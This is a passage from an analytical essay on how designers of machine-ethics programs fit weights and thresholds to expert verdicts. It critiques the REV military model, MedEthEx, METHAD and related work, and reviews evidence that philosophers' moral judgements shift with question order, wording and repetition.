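| Military experts | −0.246 | 37.7% |
| All experts | −0.252 | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36.4% |
| REV, civilians only | −0.378 | 31.1% |
| REV, equal weights | −0.644 | 17.8% |

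Reed and colleagues conclude that the fitted model can replicate the trade-offs experts make, since it agreed with the experts more than any other class of rater did, and more than the experts agreed with one another. They also conclude that no principle, even the one protecting civilians, completely outweighed the others.

### Only the order of the weights matters

The analysis from here to the designers' own assessment is not in the article, although it uses only the article's figures.

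In every scenario, each plan violates exactly one principle, so the model recommends the plan that violates the principle with the lower weight. Only the order of the weights affects the six verdicts. Weights of 1.00, 0.65, 0.25 and 0 give the same verdicts as 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, or as 1.00, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The experts' answers can support an order for the four principles, but they don't determine the values 0.65 and 0.25.

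The 625 combinations in the first phase could produce only 75 different sets of verdicts, one for each way of ranking four principles with ties allowed. Five of the 625 combinations rank the principles in the same order as the final weights, so their scores could differ only because of the random splits. The small changes in the second phase could improve the fit only by breaking a tie or changing the order. Averaging over 1,000 splits leaves a typical error in γ of about 0.0016, sixteen times the improvement at which the search stopped. The second digit of 0.65 probably came from that random error.

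These numbers would matter when a plan violates two principles. Suppose one plan harms civilians, while the other is both unnecessary and disproportionate. With the published weights, the first plan totals 1.00 and the second 0.90, so the model recommends the second. If necessity instead had a weight of 0.75 and proportionality 0.30, which would fit the survey equally well, the second plan would total 1.05 and the model would recommend the plan that harms civilians.

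The weight of zero for prospect of success is no better supported. Reed and colleagues suggest that future work might explain it, or replace the principle with one that has a nonzero weight. But any weight below proportionality's 0.25 would give the same verdicts, so the survey is not evidence that experts ignore a plan's chances of success. With a weight of zero, the model rates a hopeless attack the same as an equally destructive one that is likely to succeed.

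The weights can't support the claim that no principle overshadows the others, because weights of 1.00, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would fit just as well, and with those the civilian principle dominates. The experts' answers are better evidence, because many experts were evidently willing to put something other than sparing civilians first. The civilians-only version of REV favours one plan in three scenarios and outputs "neither" in the others. If experts answered "neither" equally often in every scenario, we can estimate from this version's score that about 44 per cent of their answers in those three scenarios favoured the plan that spared civilians and about 38 per cent favoured the other plan.

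The calibration also offers no evidence about scaling. The formula allows for degrees of violation, but the software recorded only which principle each plan violated. REV would have treated the ground assault on the village the same way if it had harmed seven civilians instead of 700.

### What the agreement scores mean

Equal weights came last, well below random answers. Reed and colleagues included that version to test the assumption, common in ethical codes, that all principles count equally. But equal weights make the two plans tie in every scenario, so this version always answers "neither". Its score of 17.8 per cent is simply the share of expert answers that were "neither". The random raters provide a check on this reading. Each had a 40 per cent chance of favouring a given plan and a 20 per cent chance of answering "neither", so they should have matched

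0.4 × 82.2% + 0.2 × 17.8% ≈ 36.4%

of the experts' answers, which is the figure in the table.

With the fitted weights, REV never answers "neither", so all its matches come from the 82.2 per cent of answers that chose one of the two plans. It matched about 57 per cent of those. A coin toss between the plans would match half of them, or 41.1 per cent of all answers, which is more than any group of people or the refitted Metric of Evil matched. So more than a third of REV's lead over the experts comes from its never answering "neither".

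Much of the remaining lead comes from picking the majority's plan. If 57 per cent of the experts who take a side favour one plan, a model that always picks that plan will match 57 per cent of them, while two of those experts chosen at random will agree only 0.57² + 0.43² ≈ 51 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote would have the same advantage over the average expert. The fit doesn't mean that REV's verdicts are better than the experts', or that it captures the principles behind their answers.

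The fit was also measured on the same answers used to produce it, because Reed and colleagues calibrated the model on all six scenarios and held none back for testing. This matters a great deal when the experts are so evenly divided. The 86 experts gave 516 answers, of which about 424 took a side. If those had all been coin tosses, the best order of four principles, chosen after the fact, would still have matched about 54 per cent of them, only a little below the actual 57 per cent.

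The significance tests look more impressive than this. Reed and colleagues report that REV's lead over the next rater has a P-value below 0.001, meaning that a lead this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if there were no real difference. But they ran the tests as if the 1,000 random splits were a sample of 1,000, although every split reshuffles the same 86 people. Splitting them 10,000 times would make the differences look even more certain without adding any new opinions. Some of the P-values in the article correspond to even larger samples, such as 55,000 observations for the 55 non-experts. The tests show that the averages would barely change with further reshuffling, but they can't show that another group of experts or another six scenarios would produce the same ranking.

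The refitted Metric of Evil did worse than chance, which is puzzling because a formula with 27 weights should match six scenarios at least as well as one with four. The search may have missed the best weights, or the model may often have scored the plans as equally evil. Reed and colleagues don't give the details of the refit, so its figure of 51 per cent for civilian casualties deserves no more confidence than the earlier 90 per cent.

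### The designers' own assessment

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that REV gives a principle the same weight in every situation, and that philosophers may object that self-defence can outweigh justice in one case and not in another. Separate weights for each type of scenario might improve the model, but the researchers expect the types to be very difficult to define. They warn that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable plan. They do not claim that the model reproduces how people think, and they mention a participant who could often see much better options than the two on offer.

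Reed and his colleagues justify carrying on partly by citing Dawes's finding that simple weighted sums can predict well when somebody has chosen the right inputs. In a 2013 University of Alabama in Huntsville news item, *Reed earns first UAH modeling and simulation program doctorate*, Reed describes REV as a simple design with complex inputs and says a significant part of the problem was defining what the team was trying to model. He and his colleagues argue that patterns emerged even though the experts disagreed, that many participants said they made decisions by weighing principles or other difficult trade-offs, and that the approach might extend to law and medicine.

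This is a fair case for further research. The survey gives some support to a rough order of principles, and a commander might benefit from having to ask which principles a plan violates. But the designers' claim that REV is "rather accurate" because of "the proper choices of principles and weights" goes beyond the evidence. The experts' verdicts played no part in the choice of principles and did not determine how large the weights should be.

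### Models from 2025

More recent military models have relied on simulation. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) points out that decision analysts usually assume a person can supply the weights, but a military simulation may explore too many possibilities for anyone to examine. It proposes calculating the weights automatically and illustrates this with an invented case about an autonomous weapon. The designer no longer chooses each weight, but she still has to justify the rule that produces them, and an invented case can't show that the weights are morally right.

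*A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025), a conference paper reprinted in *In Compliance Magazine*, describes a formula for AI fighter pilots. The formula combines weighted principles from the United States, the European Union, South Korea and China with the law of armed conflict, and adjusts the result for tactical factors such as time pressure. The researchers tried 100 combinations of parameter values and 1,000 sets of battlefield conditions on 38 scenarios and recorded how much the scores varied, but did not compare any scores with expert verdicts.

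They recommend autonomous decisions in the scenarios with stable scores, including a limited air strike in a populated area. But a program can be stable and wrong, as it would be if it approved every strike. The sorting of scenarios is also unreliable. The text describes the escort of a threatened civilian aircraft as one of the most unstable scenarios, while the table lists it as stable, and four of the 38 scenarios appear in no group.

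The researchers also report that scores varied least when national ethics and the law of armed conflict had roughly equal weight, and they call this the optimal balance. Averaging two fluctuating numbers often produces something steadier than either, even if one of them has nothing to do with ethics. If the two fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, equal weights give the steadiest average.

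## Learning the numbers from medical cases

A designer who wants her formula to reflect people's priorities can ask them directly how much more important it is to avoid harming a patient than to respect his wishes. She can also collect their judgments about particular cases and infer the priorities from those, as the designers of the two military models did with plans of attack. Researchers have tried both methods in medicine, where hospitals have to settle hard cases and ethicists have published answers to many of them.

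### Asking people for their priorities

A common way of asking people for weights is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, developed by Thomas Saaty. Organisations use it for tasks such as choosing projects and allocating resources. For each pair of principles, the person says which matters more and how strongly, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose an ethicist rates non-maleficence 2 against autonomy and 4 against beneficence, and rates autonomy 3 against beneficence. The reverse comparisons get the reciprocals, so autonomy is rated 1/2 against non-maleficence.

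| | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Beneficence | Cube root of row product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Autonomy | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| Beneficence | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

To get the weights, the designer multiplies the numbers in each row, takes the cube root of each product and divides each root by the total of the three. With more than three principles, Saaty's method uses the main eigenvector of the table, which a computer can find. The two calculations give the same answer for three principles.

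The ethicist's answers are slightly inconsistent. If non-maleficence is twice as important as autonomy, and autonomy is three times as important as beneficence, then non-maleficence should be six times as important as beneficence, but she said four. The method measures this inconsistency with a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfectly consistent answers and about 1 for random ones. Hers is about 0.02, well below the limit of 0.10 that Saaty recommends. If she had said beneficence was twice as important as non-maleficence, her answers would have been circular and the ratio would have been above 0.6. The method would still have returned weights of 0.33 for non-maleficence, 0.38 for autonomy and 0.29 for beneficence.

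Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether such weights predict what people think about actual dilemmas. Her participants were 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland. The four principles are autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made the standard framework of medical ethics. Page added confidentiality and truth-telling, so the students compared fifteen pairs of principles.

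Before making the comparisons, the students read four scenarios. One was about ownership and privacy in fertility treatment, and another set a doctor's right to confidentiality against possible harm to his future patients. The third was about a patient who wanted to end his life, and the last was about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses. The students rated how ethical the action in each was and said whether they would have done the same.

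Non-maleficence received an average weight of 0.25. Justice, autonomy and confidentiality received 0.16 each, beneficence 0.15 and truth-telling 0.12. By Page's figures, the weight for non-maleficence is about one and a half times the next largest, although she writes that it is twice as large as any other. Individual students' weights varied widely. One student gave non-maleficence 0.48, while another gave it 0.07 and gave confidentiality 0.47.

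The weights did not predict the judgements. The 24 correlations between the weights and the ethical ratings ranged from −0.17 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant. The weights did not predict the students' intentions either. A sample of 94 can be too small to detect a weak relationship, but a correlation of 0.17 would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

The students' average consistency ratio was 0.32, so part of the problem may be noise. Page thinks it more likely that nobody yet has a good model of how people apply principles to cases, and suggests that the details of a case may change the weights. The students may also have scored the cases differently. Two people who give autonomy the same weight will disagree about the transfusion if only one thinks the parents' autonomy extends to their child's blood.

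Even if these weights had predicted the ratings, a designer would find it hard to use a value such as 0.25 for non-maleficence in a formula that multiplies it by a score. Page deliberately described the principles without any situation, so the students were not comparing a particular amount of harm with a particular loss of autonomy. The direct importance ratings that ignored the range of outcomes have a similar problem.

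### From weights to lower bounds

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, instead learned the numbers from verdicts. Their first two programs, built with the computer scientist Chris Armen, still used ordinary sums. Jeremy, named after Jeremy Bentham, added up pleasure and displeasure. It converted the user's answers into fixed scaling factors, such as 2 for "very pleasurable" and 0.5 for "somewhat likely". W.D., named after Ross, used a sum of Ross's duties with adjustable weights.

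Anderson, Anderson and Armen soon gave up the weights, arguing in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that linear weights can't express the relationships between duties. Their next program, MedEthEx, advises on a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson et al. present the program as a first step towards machines that can deal with people who need health care in an ethically sensitive way.

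In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The program grades both actions from −2 to +2 on each of three duties.

| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference (accept minus try again) | −4 | −4 | +3 |

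Trying again scores only −1 on autonomy because nobody proposes to force the drug on him. The ethicists conclude that the worker should accept the refusal, since the patient's decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

MedEthEx learned from this case and three others. In the table, each difference is the right action's score minus the wrong one's.

| Patient refuses | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
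|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

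The program also received the four cases with the actions swapped, as examples of the wrong answer. It then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general rules covering all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. It produced four clauses, each setting a lower bound on every difference.

| Clause | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
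| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all three bounds in any one row. A bound of −4 has no effect, because no difference can be lower. Clause 1 therefore depends only on autonomy, and it decides the antibiotic case even though the patient will probably die. Anderson and colleagues translate the four clauses into the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and there is either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

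### Why the weights failed

The training cases show why no weighted sum could have learned this principle from these scores. The calculations here are not in the 2006 article, but they use its figures. Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires

3a > 4n + 4b

so autonomy must weigh more than one and a third times as much as the other two duties together. The chemotherapy case requires

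2n + 2b > 2a

so autonomy must weigh less than the other two together. No positive weights satisfy both.

The weighted sum fails as much because of the scores as because of the addition. On the Andersons' scale, accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than the alternative, and accepting a less autonomous one scores 2 points higher. If the designer had set those differences at 11 and 2.5, a weighted sum with weights of 1.5 for non-maleficence and 1 for each of the other duties would reproduce the program's verdict in every case the program can represent. The lower bounds work without this adjustment because in this dilemma they depend only on the order of the grades. A designer who uses them doesn't have to decide how much wider than one point the gap between full and partial autonomy should be.

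Anderson and colleagues also stress how little training the program needed. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, from two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit, and after training on four, the program got the other 14 right. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the answer to one case can imply the answers to others. If a worker should accept an autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, she should also accept one that will do him less harm, and that alone determines the answer in eight cases. Similar reasoning from the other three training cases determines it in four more.

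The two remaining cases are refusals that are not fully autonomous and risk some or severe harm, but no loss in quality of life. The training verdicts are compatible with either answer. MedEthEx recommends trying again because its search is biased toward clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The Andersons count that answer as correct, and it probably is, but the words "any violation of non-maleficence" in the learned principle partly reflect a programmer's preference for simple rules.

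### Learning the duties as well

MedEthEx learned how to combine three duties, but people had chosen the duties and the range of scores. In 2009, Anderson and Anderson planned to let the program learn these too, starting only from the assumption that every dilemma involves at least one duty. The method looks for contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicists give different verdicts, either a morally relevant feature is missing or the range of scores is too coarse.

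Suppose two patients refuse an antibiotic for the same confused reason and would suffer equally mild harm, but one has an infection that could spread to his family. The ethicist might challenge his refusal and accept the other patient's. The three original duties concern only the patient, so both cases get the same scores, and the program has to prompt the ethicist to identify the difference. The ethicist would answer that other people are at risk, and the program would add a duty to protect them.

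The Andersons built this into GenEth, a program that derives duties, ranges and a principle from an ethicist's answers to its questions about cases in any field. In a test reported in their 2018 article, five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four fields, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her, 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent) matched. This is good agreement, although the Andersons selected the fields and questions.

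GenEth still can't identify a duty that its ethicist overlooks in every case. It prompts for a new feature only when two verdicts conflict, so if nobody enters a case involving a patient with a contagious infection, the principle won't account for contagion.

### When the ethicists disagree

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They also think the Andersons' scores can't protect autonomy when many people stand to gain from violating it. In their example, a company testifies falsely against a manager unjustly accused of fraud, because sending her to prison will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders gain one point each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their gains, but with only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy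 should matter more because more people would profit from violating it.

This is a strong objection to any formula that adds up benefits person by person. It has less force against MedEthEx, which includes the number of people affected in a score capped at +2. Clause 1 also protects autonomy whatever the other scores are, so it would protect the manager no matter how many shareholders there were. But the cap creates a different problem, because saving ten people and saving ten thousand may both count as +2.

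Hooker and Kim propose rules that need no weights. Under their main test, an act is wrong if the agent's reasons for it would no longer hold if everyone with the same reasons did it. Lying for convenience fails this test because nobody would believe the lies. Their rules also forbid interfering with other people's plans, but Hooker and Kim take the concept of interference to be clear enough for practical purposes and don't analyse it further. A programmer would have to make it more precise, and might need a threshold.

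They also complain that the Andersons' method is no help where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson had already replied that people who dwell on unresolved issues such as abortion overlook how much ethicists agree about, and that breaking a dispute into duties and scores may resolve it or at least show exactly where the parties differ. The Andersons would probably not allow machines to act where ethicists have reached no consensus.

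Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may be unable to abstain, because not choosing is itself a choice. They are right about a care robot alone with a patient who has refused his pills, since doing nothing amounts to accepting the refusal. But an adviser such as MedEthEx can pass the case to the doctor. The Andersons' policy therefore suits advisers better than it suits the autonomous machines they eventually hoped to build.

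### A network trained on ethics committees

MedEthEx could advise on only one kind of dilemma. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), Meier, Hein and colleagues wanted to cover a wider range, including abortion, treatment of children, advance directives and requests for futile treatment. They thought that true-or-false rules like the Andersons' would work poorly in unclear cases and grow into a long, convoluted list. Their program, METHAD, recommends for or against a medical intervention.

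METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which each node stands for something a person can name. Some nodes represent facts, such as whether the patient can make his own decisions, and others represent principles, such as autonomy. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections, and each connection has a strength, which may be negative. The program updates every node in steps:

new value of a node = f(Σ strength × value of the connected node)

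where the sum runs over all the nodes that feed into it and f is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose an adult patient has full capacity, and the connections to the autonomy node from "capacity" and "adult" have invented strengths of 0.8 and 0.4. They add up to 1.2, which a standard S-curve turns into 0.77. The autonomy node passes that value on to others, and the program repeats the calculation until the values settle. An output of 0.5 or more counts as approval of the intervention.

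The user enters twenty facts about the case, including the likely gain or loss in length and quality of life, the patient's willingness to take risks, and how well any advance directive fits the situation. A genetic algorithm, which Alcaraz and colleagues also used, searches for connection strengths that bring the outputs close to the known answers.

Those answers came from 69 cases in published clinical ethics collections. Where a collection suggested a solution, Meier and colleagues used it. Otherwise, their institute's ethics team judged what an ethics committee would most likely decide. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, Meier and Hein (2023) accept that committee decisions are not morally objective and say they aim to replicate what committees typically recommend.

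The researchers trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the other third. They did this with three different splits, fitting ten models to each because a genetic algorithm depends partly on chance.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
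| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

One would expect the drop from 92 to 75 per cent after fitting 54 strengths to about 46 cases. Dawes's rule of thumb is 15 to 20 observations per input, or 300 to 400 cases for a program with twenty inputs. Meier and colleagues also say they would need to add hundreds of cases, and they present METHAD as a proof of concept.

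Even the 75 per cent is hard to interpret. The researchers don't report how many of the 69 answers favoured treatment, so a reader can't tell how well a program would do by always recommending it. They also added variations that each changed one fact about a case, and don't say whether each variation was kept in the same set, training or test, as its original. If some weren't, the program may have been trained on near-copies of its test cases.

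Other ethicists responded quickly. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compared METHAD with the ADC model, which bases moral judgements on the agent, the deed and the consequences. The online archive PhilArchive lists two more responses from that year. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu wrote about how to use AI ethically in making ethical decisions, while Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou called the program "A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem" in their title.

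### What the designer still decides

A designer who learns numbers from cases can give a reason for them. The Andersons can justify letting autonomy override everything else in clause 1 by pointing to the man who refused the antibiotic. METHAD's designers can say that a connection strength helps to match committee decisions. This is a weaker reason, because many sets of strengths may match those decisions equally well. The accuracy figures are averages over ten models for each split, and they can't show whether those models agree on the strength of any connection.

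But the designer still decides which considerations to include. Meier and colleagues left out justice, the fourth of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, because countries and philosophers disagree about how to share medical resources fairly. That reason is sensible, but the omission means that METHAD can recommend a treatment no matter how much it would reduce the care available to other patients. The user has to notice such cases and deal with them.

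Somebody also has to score each case, and a one-point difference can change the program's answer. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous only if the patient understands his situation and is free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fears. If a doctor regards the religious patient's objection to antibiotics as an irrational fear, she will enter +1 for autonomy where the Andersons entered +2. The lead on autonomy then drops from 3 to 2, clause 1 no longer applies, and the program's answer becomes "try again". The doctor therefore has to decide whether the patient's refusal is really his own, the hardest question in the case, before she runs the program.

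Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, makes a similar criticism of METHAD. She grants that its network is easy to inspect, since people assigned a meaning to every node and connection. But a report that autonomy or the patient's best interest played a central part doesn't specify what these terms mean in that case, and users from different cultures may understand them differently. She also calls the cut-off of 0.5 arbitrary. Meier and colleagues' own examples support her, since an output of 0.45 counts as a mistake if the ethicists' answer is 0.6, while an output of 0.55 counts as correct if their answer is 1.

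Designers can influence what the program learns most through their choice of cases. In early tests, METHAD's outputs repeatedly favoured treating competent patients against their will and were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. Many of its training cases had taught it that a large benefit with few side effects justifies treatment. The researchers reduced the error by adding variations in which the patient's autonomy decided the matter. They were surely right to protect these patients, but they knew which answers they wanted and chose data to produce them. That choice probably contributed to the 92 per cent agreement on refusals.

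Designers could defend such a choice by stating which verdicts they regard as settled and why. This would be more honest than presenting the fitted strengths as findings from the data alone.

Some proposals from 2025 differ on whether to learn the numbers. Baldi and colleagues gave a care robot assumed numbers, rather than ones learned from verdicts, for the risk and reluctance of a patient who refused medication. Dargasz wants her agent to learn thresholds from a moral judge's corrections while it works. The judge would not need to choose a training set in advance, but the agent could learn only from the situations it met, and it might have to make a serious mistake before the judge could correct it.

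## Whether expert judgement is a sound standard

The designers of the military and medical programs used expert verdicts as the standard for their numbers. They seldom spell out why, but they seem to rely on an argument like this:

1. Experts judge moral cases better than a designer who guesses at numbers.
2. The verdicts that a designer collects from experts are considered and stable.
3. Verdicts on a sample of cases carry over to new cases.
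4. Parameters fitted to expert verdicts are therefore better than parameters set by fiat.

The conclusion requires only that experts be a better guide than the designer's own guess, even if they are sometimes wrong. All three premises are open to dispute, though, and there is a good deal of experimental evidence against the claim that verdicts are stable.

### Moral expertise

Ethicists have an advantage over Ana's designer because they have thought about more cases, know more of the arguments, and usually have nothing to gain from the answer. Anderson and Anderson note that people who rely on intuition tend to emphasise whichever duty lets them rationalise what suits them, which is a reason to ask an outsider. They also say that medical ethicists agree as much as they do because doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital boards needed answers to pressing problems, which led ethicists to discuss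 many specific cases and reach a consensus on some of them.

It is harder to show that this consensus amounts to knowledge. Nobody can check an ethicist's verdict on Ana the way Dawes could check predictions against later ratings, and discussion can bring ethicists closer to agreement without making them more accurate. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) argue that anyone defending philosophical expertise has to show that philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better, meaning less influenced by irrelevant factors. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, compared moral philosophers with laypeople in a large online experiment and found their verdicts fairly close, without the stark differences one would expect in chess or mathematics. If that is typical, a designer gains little by asking ethicists instead of laypeople.

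On some questions, however, the choice of experts matters a great deal. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on who should receive scarce organs. In one study, ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies. In another, kidney specialists concentrated on patients' health and wanted policymakers to handle the social questions. A designer who calibrated to those specialists might give a patient's dependent children a very low weight, when the specialists may just think that weighing them is somebody else's job.

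Experts can also be vaguest about the trade-offs for which a designer needs numbers. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, discuss a German committee that wrote ethical guidelines for automated vehicles. The committee flatly prohibited distinctions based on age or gender but was much vaguer about trade-offs. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, then added that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". According to an official explanation of the guidelines, the software can't always save the driver, but it can't put the driver last either. No designer could turn this guidance into a weight, though Awad and colleagues find the vagueness understandable, since a clearer position would have required some members to stand behind a trade-off they rejected.

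### From "is" to "ought"

A survey of experts only establishes what they think, however good they are. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that facts about what people think don't by themselves imply what ought to happen. It doesn't follow from "Many people find deception to be unethical" that deception is unethical. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that successfully imitated the Twitter users it learned from, with the terrible result that it began to repeat their racist and misogynistic remarks.

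A designer could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this might repair the logic, but ask what justifies the premise. They add that somebody has to check the training data for bias, and that checking it with principles learned from the same data would be circular.

The best reply is that expert verdicts are evidence of what is right, and don't make it right. Similarly, a radiologist's opinion is a good reason to believe that a patient has a tumour, but doesn't cause the tumour. The designer then needs only the premise that careful ethicists are probably right when they agree, which is much weaker than the premise that machines should imitate us. This answers the charge of bad logic, but she still has to defend the weaker premise, because a hospital can check its radiologists against biopsies and she has no similar check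 for ethicists.

Kim and colleagues would give surveys a smaller role, taking principles from ethical theory and using data only to settle the factual questions those principles raise. For example, a lie fails the test that Hooker and Kim proposed if it would stop working once everyone told it, and data could help show which lies would. This approach avoids fitting weights and thresholds to opinions. But the principles need a defence, and Kim and colleagues explain only briefly why they find theirs reasonable. Philosophers usually defend a principle partly by showing that it gives acceptable verdicts in particular cases, so judgements about cases would probably still be used as evidence.

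The objection also applies to a designer who simply picks the numbers herself. Her choice of 5 is a fact about one person's opinion, and no moral conclusion follows from that either.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested whether professional philosophers' verdicts depend on things that should not matter. Their paper *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports their second experiment, which tested whether more specific expertise or more time to think would reduce the effect.

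This time they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone saw Switch, the standard version, in which somebody diverts a boxcar from five people towards one. The other case was either Push, in which somebody shoves a man into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which somebody uses a lever to drop him there. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

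| Who gave both cases the same rating | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers as a group shifted about as much as the others. The forced delay roughly doubled the time people took but did not detectably reduce the order effect. Familiarity with the problem, self-declared expertise and a previously stable opinion did not detectably reduce it either. The ethics specialists shifted more than other philosophers, although that difference may be due to chance.

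Across all participants, the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 means neither good nor bad, a program fitted to these averages would rate diverting the boxcar as mildly good if its designer had put Switch first in the questionnaire, and mildly bad if she had put it second.

Wording had an even larger effect. In another of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's cases, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and the choice is between two programmes. One will certainly save 200 people. The other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the question described how many would die, but only 32 per cent when it described how many would be saved. A designer who used such answers to decide how much risk a program should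 take could get either result, depending on the wording.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these answers may be rational, because "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If it did, the same wording should have had the same effect when people saw it second, but their answers moved towards an even split. Experts who knew about this kind of question should also have been less likely to misread it.

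Other evidence is more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann tried five kinds of framing and found a clear effect on philosophers for only one, the same contrast between saving and dying. In a case about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five who would survive or the man who would die. Horvath and Wiegmann detected no such effect among philosophers. The order of cases may also affect philosophers' support for general principles less than it affects their verdicts on the cases. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers supported the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect, when they saw the cases in one order, and 46 per cent did in the other, but the 2015 experiment found almost no difference.

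These results are a problem for calibration because a designer who sends ethicists a questionnaire is doing much the same thing as the experimenters. They may be less of a problem for philosophy itself, since one could object that philosophers don't normally judge a string of short cases with no surrounding argument. The designer can at least vary the order and wording at random, so that the effects partly cancel out across the group.

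### People who disagree with themselves

Order effects show that a verdict could have been different under other conditions. Researchers have also measured how often people change their answers when they see the same case again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked members of the public which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants in the main study saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of those pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed the answers of 52 people.

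People gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial ones. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three. Only five of the 52 people were consistent across all six pairs. Carelessness was probably not the main cause of the inconsistency, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

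Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person in different sessions matched on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73 per cent for models of different people. By this measure, people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with other people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting, since even a perfectly consistent artificial chooser scored only 89 per cent.

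People were least stable when they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. This is a serious problem for calibration because close calls are also the most informative cases. Ana's designer learned almost everything about the weight of beneficence from the strangers who faced between four and six hours of pain. She would have got a reliable answer about a stranger who faced a month of pain, but it would have taught her very little.

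She can ask again. Suppose an ethicist gives her usual answer to a close case 86 per cent of the time, and her lapses are independent. If the designer asks once about each of three close cases, the chance of getting the usual answer to all three is

0.86³ ≈ 0.64

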